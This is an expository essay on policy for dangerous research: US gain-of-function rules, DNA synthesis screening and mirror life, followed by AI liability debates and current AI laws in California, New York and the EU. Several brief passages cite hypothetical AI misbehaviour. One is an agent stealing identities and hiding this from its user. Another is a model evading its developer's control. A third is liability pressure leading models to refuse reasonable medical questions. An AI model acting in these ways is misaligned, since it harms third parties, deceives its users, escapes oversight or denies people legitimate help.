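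A project that only might have such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous research and can still get funding. Before applying, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it is "potential" dangerous research, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits and plan how to change the experiment to keep it permissible. A single independent board then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency. If the work later unexpectedly becomes prohibited, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

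The board may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work raises no concern. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and any new federal money for life sciences for up to five years.

Reviewers under the 2017 framework asked whether a dangerous experiment was justified, while the new board mainly has to make sure that a project isn't prohibited. The policy has no separate test of whether a safer method exists, although its requirement to change the experiment will often have the same effect. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

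### Vague words and lost research

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, describes the policy as a "single, clear standard". Many scientists disagree, including some who had wanted tighter rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of risky flu experiments, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网.

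The policy's wording partly supports Lipsitch. It relies on the difference between a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome and a mere potential for one, but defines only the second, as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial. The policy is also unclear about how much benefits count. The main text treats the prohibition as absolute, but a footnote includes an instruction to weigh a project's contribution to new medicines against its dangers. A reader could use that footnote to justify approving many projects, or could ignore it.

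A broad definition can cover tuberculosis research, even though a laboratory strain is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because the disease usually spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Tuberculosis often becomes resistant to drugs, and scientists who study how this happens may produce resistant bacteria, which is one of the seven outcomes. The requirement of serious consequences for society ought to exempt most of this work, but that will depend on how cautiously people apply it.

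Laboratories have reason to be nervous. Suppose one gets $2 million a year in federal grants and thinks there is a 2% chance officials will later decide that an experiment broke the rules. Losing its funding for five years would cost it $10 million, so the expected penalty is $200,000. Many useful experiments are worth less than that to the laboratory, though not to the public. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall went further than Lipsitch and said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

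The 2017 framework expressly left out surveillance of natural viruses and the development of vaccines. The new policy offers a more general assurance that it doesn't prohibit essential medical products. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, said that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers argued for investing in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Infectious disease specialists gave similar warnings to Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

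These objections are stronger against the definition than against having a prohibition. A better policy could keep the prohibition only for pathogens that can spread widely among people, animals or crops, and send the rest to ordinary review. The policy does allow a faster review, within 30 days, for work needed in a declared emergency or for national security. This helps somewhat once an outbreak has started, but researchers do much of the useful work years earlier.

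The old pause continues for now. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, a deadline that passed in mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the affected NIH projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements.

### Laboratories without public money

All these rules are conditions of federal funding. A university that takes any federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field, including privately funded projects, and report the dangerous ones every year. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would need a new statute. Regulations on listed pathogens do bind private laboratories, but they may not cover a new or unlisted virus.

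The gap dates from Asilomar. NIH attached conditions to its grants because it could do so without a new law from Congress. But in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory within its limits, however it was funded. Britain and the European Union also use legislation, which requires any laboratory, public or private, to get official consent before it works with the most dangerous genetically modified microbes.

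NIH now proposes to replace its 1976 guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes this as ending a system designed for one technique. The draft would cover a wider range of dangerous work and remove some paperwork for safe work. Like the old rules, though, it would bind only institutions that NIH supports (NIH, 2026).

A germ made with private money is as contagious as one made with public money, so scientists have the same duties whoever funds them. Funding affects only which scientists the government can most easily control.

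The World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in 2022 as voluntary guidance for governments, funders, universities, publishers and companies. It covers accidents, theft and misuse. WHO also asks these groups to consider fairness between countries and towards later generations, which the American policy hardly mentions. The framework does not list forbidden experiments or create a board that could refuse them, and each government decides what to adopt.

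The WHO framework can therefore help a country write its first rules, but it does little to restrain a laboratory that doesn't want to be regulated. The United States instead uses its funding to influence research abroad. Its 2026 policy bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern and requires foreign laboratories elsewhere to meet American safety standards. These conditions don't restrain work funded by other governments or private donors either.

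### Screening orders for DNA

Another way to limit dangerous work is to control its materials. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, and some own benchtop machines that print it. In 2002, scientists showed they could build poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps, beginning with software that companies used voluntarily to check orders for dangerous sequences.

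In 2024 the US government required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders, but suppliers largely vouched for their own screening. A stricter policy of 5 November 2026 requires them to use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the security charity NTI, sets out the main requirements. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines that make DNA or RNA must refuse any job that an approved system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under tested conditions.

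NIH grant holders have until 13 July 2027 to switch to approved suppliers of DNA, and until 11 October 2027 to do the same for the machines that make it. The 2024 requirements apply until then.

Drawing on coverage in *Science*, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that several biologists welcomed the policy and listed its weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt worries that someone could split an order among suppliers so that none of them notices anything. Gronvall points out that the policy only encourages makers to buy back benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part on time.

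The largest gap is again privately funded work. A supplier with only private customers doesn't have to screen orders, and can charge less than one that does. Even if nine in ten suppliers screen and catch careless buyers nine times in ten, a determined attacker will look for one that doesn't screen.

Bills in both houses of Congress would mandate screening across the whole American market, and NTI reports that major DNA companies have endorsed such legislation. An open letter of June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), had already called for mandatory screening, and its signatories included former White House officials. The case for requiring screening is stronger than the case for banning experiments, because screening delays legitimate research only slightly.

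Britain issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American requirements to spread partly through trade, because foreign suppliers will have to meet them to sell to American customers.

### Mirror life

Rules on flu research came after scientists had made the viruses, but biologists warned about mirror life before anyone could make it. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to build such organisms. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

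Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

The same resistance would make a living mirror bacterium dangerous. Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to reversed ones. The viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria would probably have trouble attacking a mirror one too. The scientists feared that it could persist in soil and water, be impossible to remove, and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants at the same time.

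Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but the technical report concluded that some could live on nutrients that have no handedness, or that engineers could give them the ability to use ordinary food. Nobody has tested the argument on a living mirror cell, and an adequate test would require creating the danger. The evidence comes from mirror molecules and from what biologists know about immunity and ecology.

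The 38 scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, a principle that Stich had treated with respect in 1978. The scientists did not want to stop work on mirror molecules for medicine.

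Some biologists thought the warning premature. Andrew Ellington compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. The comparison is weak in one respect, because people could see the enormous uses of transistors early on, whereas the best-known uses of mirror biology need only mirror molecules, not whole organisms. Giving up the organisms therefore seems to sacrifice little, which is one of the conditions under which Gardiner's precautionary principle makes sense. The organisms may have unknown benefits, but a ban can end if someone finds them, while a mirror bacterium that had spread might be impossible to eradicate.

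In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there, and some issued a statement against creating mirror life. At meetings in Paris and Manchester later that year, participants discussed which research should still be allowed, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium.

The disagreement is now mostly about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could produce mirror drugs much more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Stopping before the ribosome gives a wide margin of safety but sacrifices some medicines. Those medicines could be kept if research stopped just before a complete cell, but then the last permitted experiment would be very close to the first forbidden one.

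A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as making a biological agent more harmful, which excludes the work from federal funding. The policy doesn't mention the mirror ribosome or any other intermediate step. It also doesn't stop a company from building a mirror cell with its own money, and 虎嗅网 reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against doing so. A law would be easier to pass now, while few laboratories have the necessary skills and no industry depends on mirror cells.

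## Should AI developers pay for mass harm even when they were careful?

Suppose an AI company tests a model thoroughly and takes every precaution that is worth its cost. A criminal then uses the model to shut down hospitals and power stations, and 1,000 people die. The company would owe the families nothing under negligence law, because it took reasonable care, but about $10 billion under strict liability, at $10 million a life. American law does little to control AI models before release, as Ramakrishnan notes, so much of the legal debate is about which rule should apply afterwards.

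### The risk that care leaves behind

The law professor Gabriel Weil is a leading advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI developers to a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour has to pay, however good the cage was. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* likewise compares advanced AI to blasting and nuclear waste, which stay dangerous even when everyone is careful.

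Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, also argues that courts ask too few questions about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects that courts would similarly check whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all when people knew so little about controlling it.

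Strict liability could therefore affect whether a company releases a model at all. Suppose a release would earn the company $300 million but carry a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of damage, even with every reasonable precaution. The expected harm is $500 million. Under negligence, a careful company can release the model and keep the $300 million. Under strict liability, a company rich enough to pay for the damage would expect to lose $200 million, so it would wait until the model was safer. Market pressure is a poor substitute because, as Weil points out, customers can stop using a product that harms them, but outsiders have no such leverage.

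Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that a rule based on foreseeable harm fits AI badly, because developers admit they don't fully know what their systems can do. Henson's main example is a program that used patient data to decide who should get extra medical care, and favoured White patients over Black ones. That was a serious injustice, but it isn't much like blasting, which courts have treated as abnormally dangerous. A court that put the program in the same category could do so with a lot of ordinary software.

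Strict liability also seems fair, because the company chose the risk and hoped to profit from it, while the victims did neither. Under Fletcher's theory of non-reciprocal risk, the company would have to pay for much the same reason. Ramakrishnan mostly leaves fairness aside, partly because law and ordinary morality are both divided about when people should pay without being at fault, and partly because preventing a biological catastrophe plausibly matters more than justice between the two sides of a lawsuit. But whatever the law required, a company that made billions from a model and offered nothing to the families of 1,000 people it had helped to kill would be treating those families badly.

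### Can the release itself be careless?

Weil takes the argument about residual risk further in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes and answers. Some AI systems may fail because of behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. Weil argues that in such cases a court can't name any reasonable precaution the company should have taken, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

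Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find that releasing the model was itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there at all. An AI company that told a jury it had no way to prevent its model's dangerous behaviour might even face punitive damages for releasing it. Ramakrishnan found no AI company that had tried this defence; they all argue that they took reasonable precautions.

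Ramakrishnan is right about what courts can do, but Weil may still be right that they usually won't do it. A drug that is too harmful for anyone is an easy case. A model that helps millions of people but has a small chance of killing thousands is much harder, because the jury would have to compare all its benefits with all its risks, which courts seldom attempt. The activity-level argument for strict liability is therefore weaker than Weil suggests, but it still has some force.

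### A bill for catastrophes only

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a model bill for legislatures to adopt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier AI developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
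- serious injury to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- property damage of $1 billion or more.

The bill covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause harm on this scale. Universities, ordinary users and businesses that build products on a model would be exempt. A company couldn't use a contract to pass the cost on to its customers, or argue in its defence that the model "acted on its own". If it published a model's weights, it would stay liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions.

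The bill's high threshold would leave most AI accidents to existing law, which avoids a common objection to applying strict liability to AI across the board. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises such proposals, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, want different rules for different uses and harms.

The harm threshold is complicated, though, because the bill counts harm over any 12-month period as well as in a single event. If a chatbot encouraged 100 separate people to kill themselves in a year, their deaths could together meet the threshold. The first 99 families might not know whether they had to prove fault until the hundredth death. The computing threshold may also become outdated quickly. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability, a company could replace a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations with an equally dangerous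 one that fell outside the bill.

### Evidence inside the company

The Future of Life Institute also argues that victims can't see the records of how a company designed, trained and tested its model, so they can't prove it was careless. Weil gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities with fake emails and hides this from the user, who has done nothing wrong. To win a negligence claim, the victims must identify a particular precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer pay in such a case without that proof.

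Ramakrishnan accepts much of this complaint but would address it within negligence law. If a model malfunctions egregiously, for example by urging a user to commit suicide or stealing from strangers, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer from the malfunction alone that the developer was careless. Courts already allow a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse onto a passer-by. A stronger version of the rule would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

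The proposal would also help victims who can't find an expert witness. Many people who understand these models well used to work for the companies, and some may still own shares in them. Others depend on the companies for access to their models. But the inference works best when the model itself does something outrageous. If a terrorist gets help with a pathogen by asking a series of innocent-looking questions, the model may have answered each one just as its developer intended. The victims would still need evidence from inside the company.

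Victims must also prove causation. In a negligence case over a skipped safety test, they must show that the test would probably have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the model works. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove that the test would have prevented the harm, but they would still have to show that the model contributed to their injuries.

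### Benefits the company doesn't keep

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, even though the company receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a feature that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases produces $100 million of benefits a year. The company earns $10 million of that, and patients get the rest. Even when the company is careful, wrong answers cause $20 million of harm a year. Society is $80 million a year better off with the feature, but under strict liability the company loses $10 million a year by offering it, so the company will withdraw it.

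Companies can also respond to liability by making a model more cautious without withdrawing it. If a developer had to pay whenever somebody used its model's medical advice to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse reasonable questions about safe doses. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market similarly.

The usual reply, made by both Shavell and Weil, is that governments should reward the benefits separately, for example through grants or tax credits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't solve the problem, because even a heavily subsidised company would save money by refusing to answer a question that might lead to a lawsuit. To change that, the government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, and it is hard to imagine officials doing this well.

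This is a strong argument against strict liability for everyday mistakes. It is weaker against the model bill, which leaves most such mistakes to existing law, but it still matters for dual-use abilities. A model that finds software flaws helps criminals break in and helps hospitals and banks repair their systems. Suppose its release prevents $5 billion of damage and enables an attack that causes $1 billion of damage. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay for the attack and get no credit for the damage prevented.

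### Which models are dangerous enough?

Courts would find it hard to introduce strict liability for AI on their own. The Third Restatement exempts activities in common usage, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers, in America and abroad. Courts have also generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. Henson would drop the common-usage test for AI, because people can't avoid a danger they don't know they are exposed to.

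A legislature could remove these obstacles, but it would still have to say which models the rule covered. There is no obvious point at which a useful skill, such as finding flaws in code, becomes an abnormally dangerous one. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it doesn't require identifying such a point.

The model bill partly avoids this problem by defining the harm instead of the skill, so once an AI model has caused a catastrophe, nobody needs to argue about whether it was capable of causing one.

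Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, suggests a more general test. Whether a company should pay for harm that wasn't its fault depends on what kind of risk remains after it has taken care, who can reduce that risk and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser fails the test because the remaining risk is that the whole market will fall, which the developer can't control and nobody can insure. The result is mixed for catastrophes caused by frontier models, because the developers are well placed to reduce the risk but the harm could be far larger than any insurance could cover.

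### Harm larger than the company

Insolvency is the most serious problem for both sides. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three sets of precautions, here called basic, advanced and comprehensive. The first three columns of the table use Ramakrishnan's figures, and the last two are derived from them.

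| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company can't lose more than $5 billion, so a 1% chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of only $50 million, although the expected damage is $2 billion. Under strict liability it therefore chooses the basic precautions, which cost it the least, at $60 million in total. The comprehensive precautions would be best for society.

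A negligence rule may improve matters, because a company that meets the court's standard owes nothing. If the court requires advanced precautions, the company can spend $50 million on them and avoid liability. It takes the extra care because basic precautions would leave it with an expected cost of $60 million.

But reasonable care should require the comprehensive precautions, which cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. If the court requires them, the company will have to spend $200 million to escape liability. That is $190 million more than the basic precautions cost, and it would avoid an expected loss of only $50 million, so the company will do better to take the basic precautions and risk bankruptcy, as it would under strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would encourage companies to adopt both of the stronger sets,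 depending on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk, but on these figures it can't get a company this small to adopt the comprehensive set. The company would take more care if the court required only the advanced precautions, because they cost $40 million more than the basic ones, which is less than the expected loss.

For a richer company, however, the comprehensive precautions become the cheapest choice once its assets exceed $37.5 billion under strict liability, or $30 billion under a negligence standard that requires those precautions. The insolvency problem can therefore disappear long before a company could pay for the whole disaster.

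Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, used figures from mid-2025 to judge which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but most of the newer companies probably couldn't. OpenAI might have needed investors to rescue it. It was growing very fast but losing billions of dollars a year, and a disaster could have frightened those investors away.

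Even the richest companies couldn't pay for the worst cases. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion. Ramakrishnan also warns that between a disaster and the court's verdict, a company that expected to go bankrupt would have little left to lose, and might race to build something even more powerful in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Punitive damages for near misses

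Nobody can collect damages for the worst disasters, so Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge AI companies for the risk of them when smaller accidents happen. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes a proposal to let people sue AI companies over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". If a company caused an accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk it had taken. Harvard's announcement of a talk by Weil (2026) describes a framework that combines such damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase as models become more dangerous.

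Suppose a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a similar but smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. The company could pay in full only for the smaller accident. To make the company take account of the larger one too, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller one happened.

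That is 100 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. Courts also normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a careful company wouldn't have to pay them under existing law. A legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness more easily than the constitutional limit.

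The right amount of punitive damages depends on the probability of a disaster that hasn't happened. If the larger disaster had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance instead of 1 in 10,000, the damages should be $100 million instead of $10 billion. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster differ by at least that factor of 100. There may also be no smaller accident to sue over. A faulty model might cause many small accidents before it caused a catastrophe, but a model that helped someone release a contagious virus might not cause any first.

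Weil argues that disagreement about the risks favors liability over regulation, because courts need only deal with harm that has occurred. That is true of ordinary compensation, but to award punitive damages for near misses, courts would have to assess the disputed risks. Liability also prevents harm only if companies expect to pay. A company that is sure its model is harmless will ignore the threat, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) suggests that the most successful developers may be those that underestimate the danger most.

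### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance would make such a company face the risk sooner, because it would have to pay a premium every year, whatever it believed. It would also give victims a source of compensation if the company went bankrupt.

Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example must also buy insurance, at a price equal to the expected cost of the cover. With $2 billion of cover, the basic precautions are still the cheapest for the developer, at $80 million against $85 million for the advanced ones. With $20 billion, the advanced precautions become the cheapest. The developer won't choose the comprehensive ones until the cover exceeds $32.5 billion. Insurance therefore helps only if the cover is very large and the insurer can tell good precautions from bad ones.

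Trout estimates that the most insurance any company can currently buy is about $20 billion, and AI companies have far less. Their existing policies almost certainly exclude war, radioactive contamination and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes for about 6–10% of the sum insured each year. Probably no one would sell more than $500 million. At those prices, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford if anyone sold it.

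Trout works for a company that insures AI and so isn't neutral, but the proposal deals with the main obstacles. Only a few frontier AI developers would need the insurance, which would have to cover at least about $2 billion of catastrophic harm. A developer couldn't buy it from its own insurance company, because the developer would still bear the risk. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could compel the insurance industry to provide the cover jointly.

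The model for this is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which created an insurance scheme for American nuclear power. Henson recounts that the industry told Congress it would abandon nuclear power unless the law limited its liability. Nobody knew how much an accident would cost. The senator in charge admitted that the government's share, $500 million, was set so as not to "frighten the country or the Congress to death".

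Operators now carry $500 million of insurance for each reactor. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute, whoever caused it. Henson puts the maximum contribution at $131 million per reactor and the total available at over $13 billion. An inflation adjustment in October 2023 raised the maximum contribution to about $158 million, so the total is now roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, victims need to prove only that it injured them and how much they lost. In 2024, Congress extended the scheme until 2065.

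Sharing the bill gives each nuclear operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Trout describes a case in which a power company ignored warnings from the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute took the warnings to the company's board and the government regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs. Insurers also inspect reactors and advise operators on preventing accidents.

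But no accident has tested the scheme's upper layer. The most expensive was Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost $71 million in claims and legal expenses, and the first layer of insurance covered all of it. To the scheme's credit, some of the money quickly reached families who had to leave their homes. The accident is little guide to how the scheme would work in a disaster that cost $200 billion.

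AI companies would also find it harder to share the cost than nuclear operators do. About 95 American reactors contribute to the nuclear pool. If five AI companies had to provide the same $16 billion, each would owe about $3 billion for an accident that one of the others had caused. And nuclear operators need a government licence to run a reactor, so the scheme's record doesn't show that insurance would work without regulation.

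Trout would also copy the nuclear scheme in limiting how much AI developers could owe. Unlimited liability would make insurance unaffordable, and Trout doubts that raising the limit much above $200 billion would make a company any more careful. But a higher limit might make the company less willing to build dangerous models at all, which is one aim of strict liability's advocates.

Compulsory insurance also weakens one of Ramakrishnan's reasons for preferring negligence, which is that strict liability works badly when a company can't pay. Trout adds that courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covered every AI company could therefore avoid negligence claims by keeping standards low across the industry. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for accidents whatever the standards were, so it would have more reason to raise them.

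### Looking for danger before it does harm

Hyperdimensional's sceptical article *How Should AI Liability Work* says advocates hope that liability will start a "race to the top" on safety. But liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability is worse in one respect, because a victim who can prove that the model caused the harm doesn't have to prove anything else about the company's conduct. Evidence that a model can do harm is then a greater legal risk to the company that collects it. Under negligence, a company can at least use a thorough investigation to show that it was careful, though the records of that investigation may also show that it knew about the danger.

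A company might choose a riskier way to release an AI model because it would be harder to trace. If criminals use a model on the company's own servers, its logs may identify them and show what the model did, but if they use a copy of openly released weights, victims may never learn which model was involved. Negligence law gives the company some reason not to exploit this, since a court could decide that publishing the weights was careless. Strict liability gives it no such reason, and the model bill's five-year rule for open releases would help only victims who could identify the AI model.

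Legislatures could improve these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose the harm they cause. Directors could also be personally liable after a catastrophe if they had never employed independent investigators. The threat of a lawsuit would then matter even to a company close to bankruptcy, because its directors could lose their own money.

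Ramakrishnan still concludes that no form of liability is enough. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities hadn't yet appeared. By 2026 such abilities were appearing, and Ramakrishnan had changed position. Ramakrishnan now argues that developers should have a legal duty to investigate and reduce the risks of their work, and that independent experts or officials should have the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

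Weil would still rely mainly on liability. Regulators have to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree so widely that the rules could easily be too weak or too strict. Companies also know more about their own models than officials do, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge. These are real advantages when a company or its insurer can pay for the harm.

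Liability rules help much less with mass harm. Neither rule would give the $5 billion company in Ramakrishnan's example a reason to spend $200 million on comprehensive precautions, even though the precautions would save society far more than they cost. A regulator could require them before the company released its model. The regulator would have to judge which precautions worked, and might get that wrong, but it wouldn't have to wait for a disaster that the company could never pay for.

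## What do current laws and lawsuits require of AI developers?

Few officials can yet order an AI company to take a precaution before it releases a model. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, but these mainly make the largest developers publish their safety plans and follow them. The European Union goes further and requires developers to reduce the risk. American plaintiffs who want more have sued under older laws on nuisance, unfair business practices and computer hacking, and some have asked courts to stop companies from developing new models.

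### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

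- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses these risks and what it will do about them. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new model, and regularly tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations of these duties, for up to $1 million each.

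SB 53 does not require any particular level of safety. A company whose framework allowed a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe could probably comply by publishing that framework and following it. But the framework is evidence of which dangers the company knew about and which precautions it thought reasonable, so it could help victims in a later negligence case.

Legislators in both states had first passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The ban was close to a negligence standard, and the state could have enforced it before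 anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act drops the ban and largely follows California's definitions. From 1 January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A company that could save $20 million by skipping a safeguard it had promised might find those penalties cheap.

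### Risk reduction in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk includes serious harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights that can spread widely, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths.

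Developers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger, and can require it to withdraw a model.

The Act doesn't specify how far a developer must reduce the risk. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to deciding in advance how much risk they will accept and to not proceeding with a model that exceeds that level. The company chooses the level, as under SB 53, but the Commission can object that the company's measures are inadequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

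### Strict liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes proving either point excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the person shows that it is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence it has been told to disclose.

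The new directive no longer lets countries cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect. The old directive, from 1985, let them cap it at about €70 million, which would cover roughly eight deaths at $10 million a life.

This is still less strict than the rule for blasting. A product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a company whose model helped a terrorist could argue that the model met that standard. In most countries the maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could be important for AI, because developers admit they don't fully understand their models.

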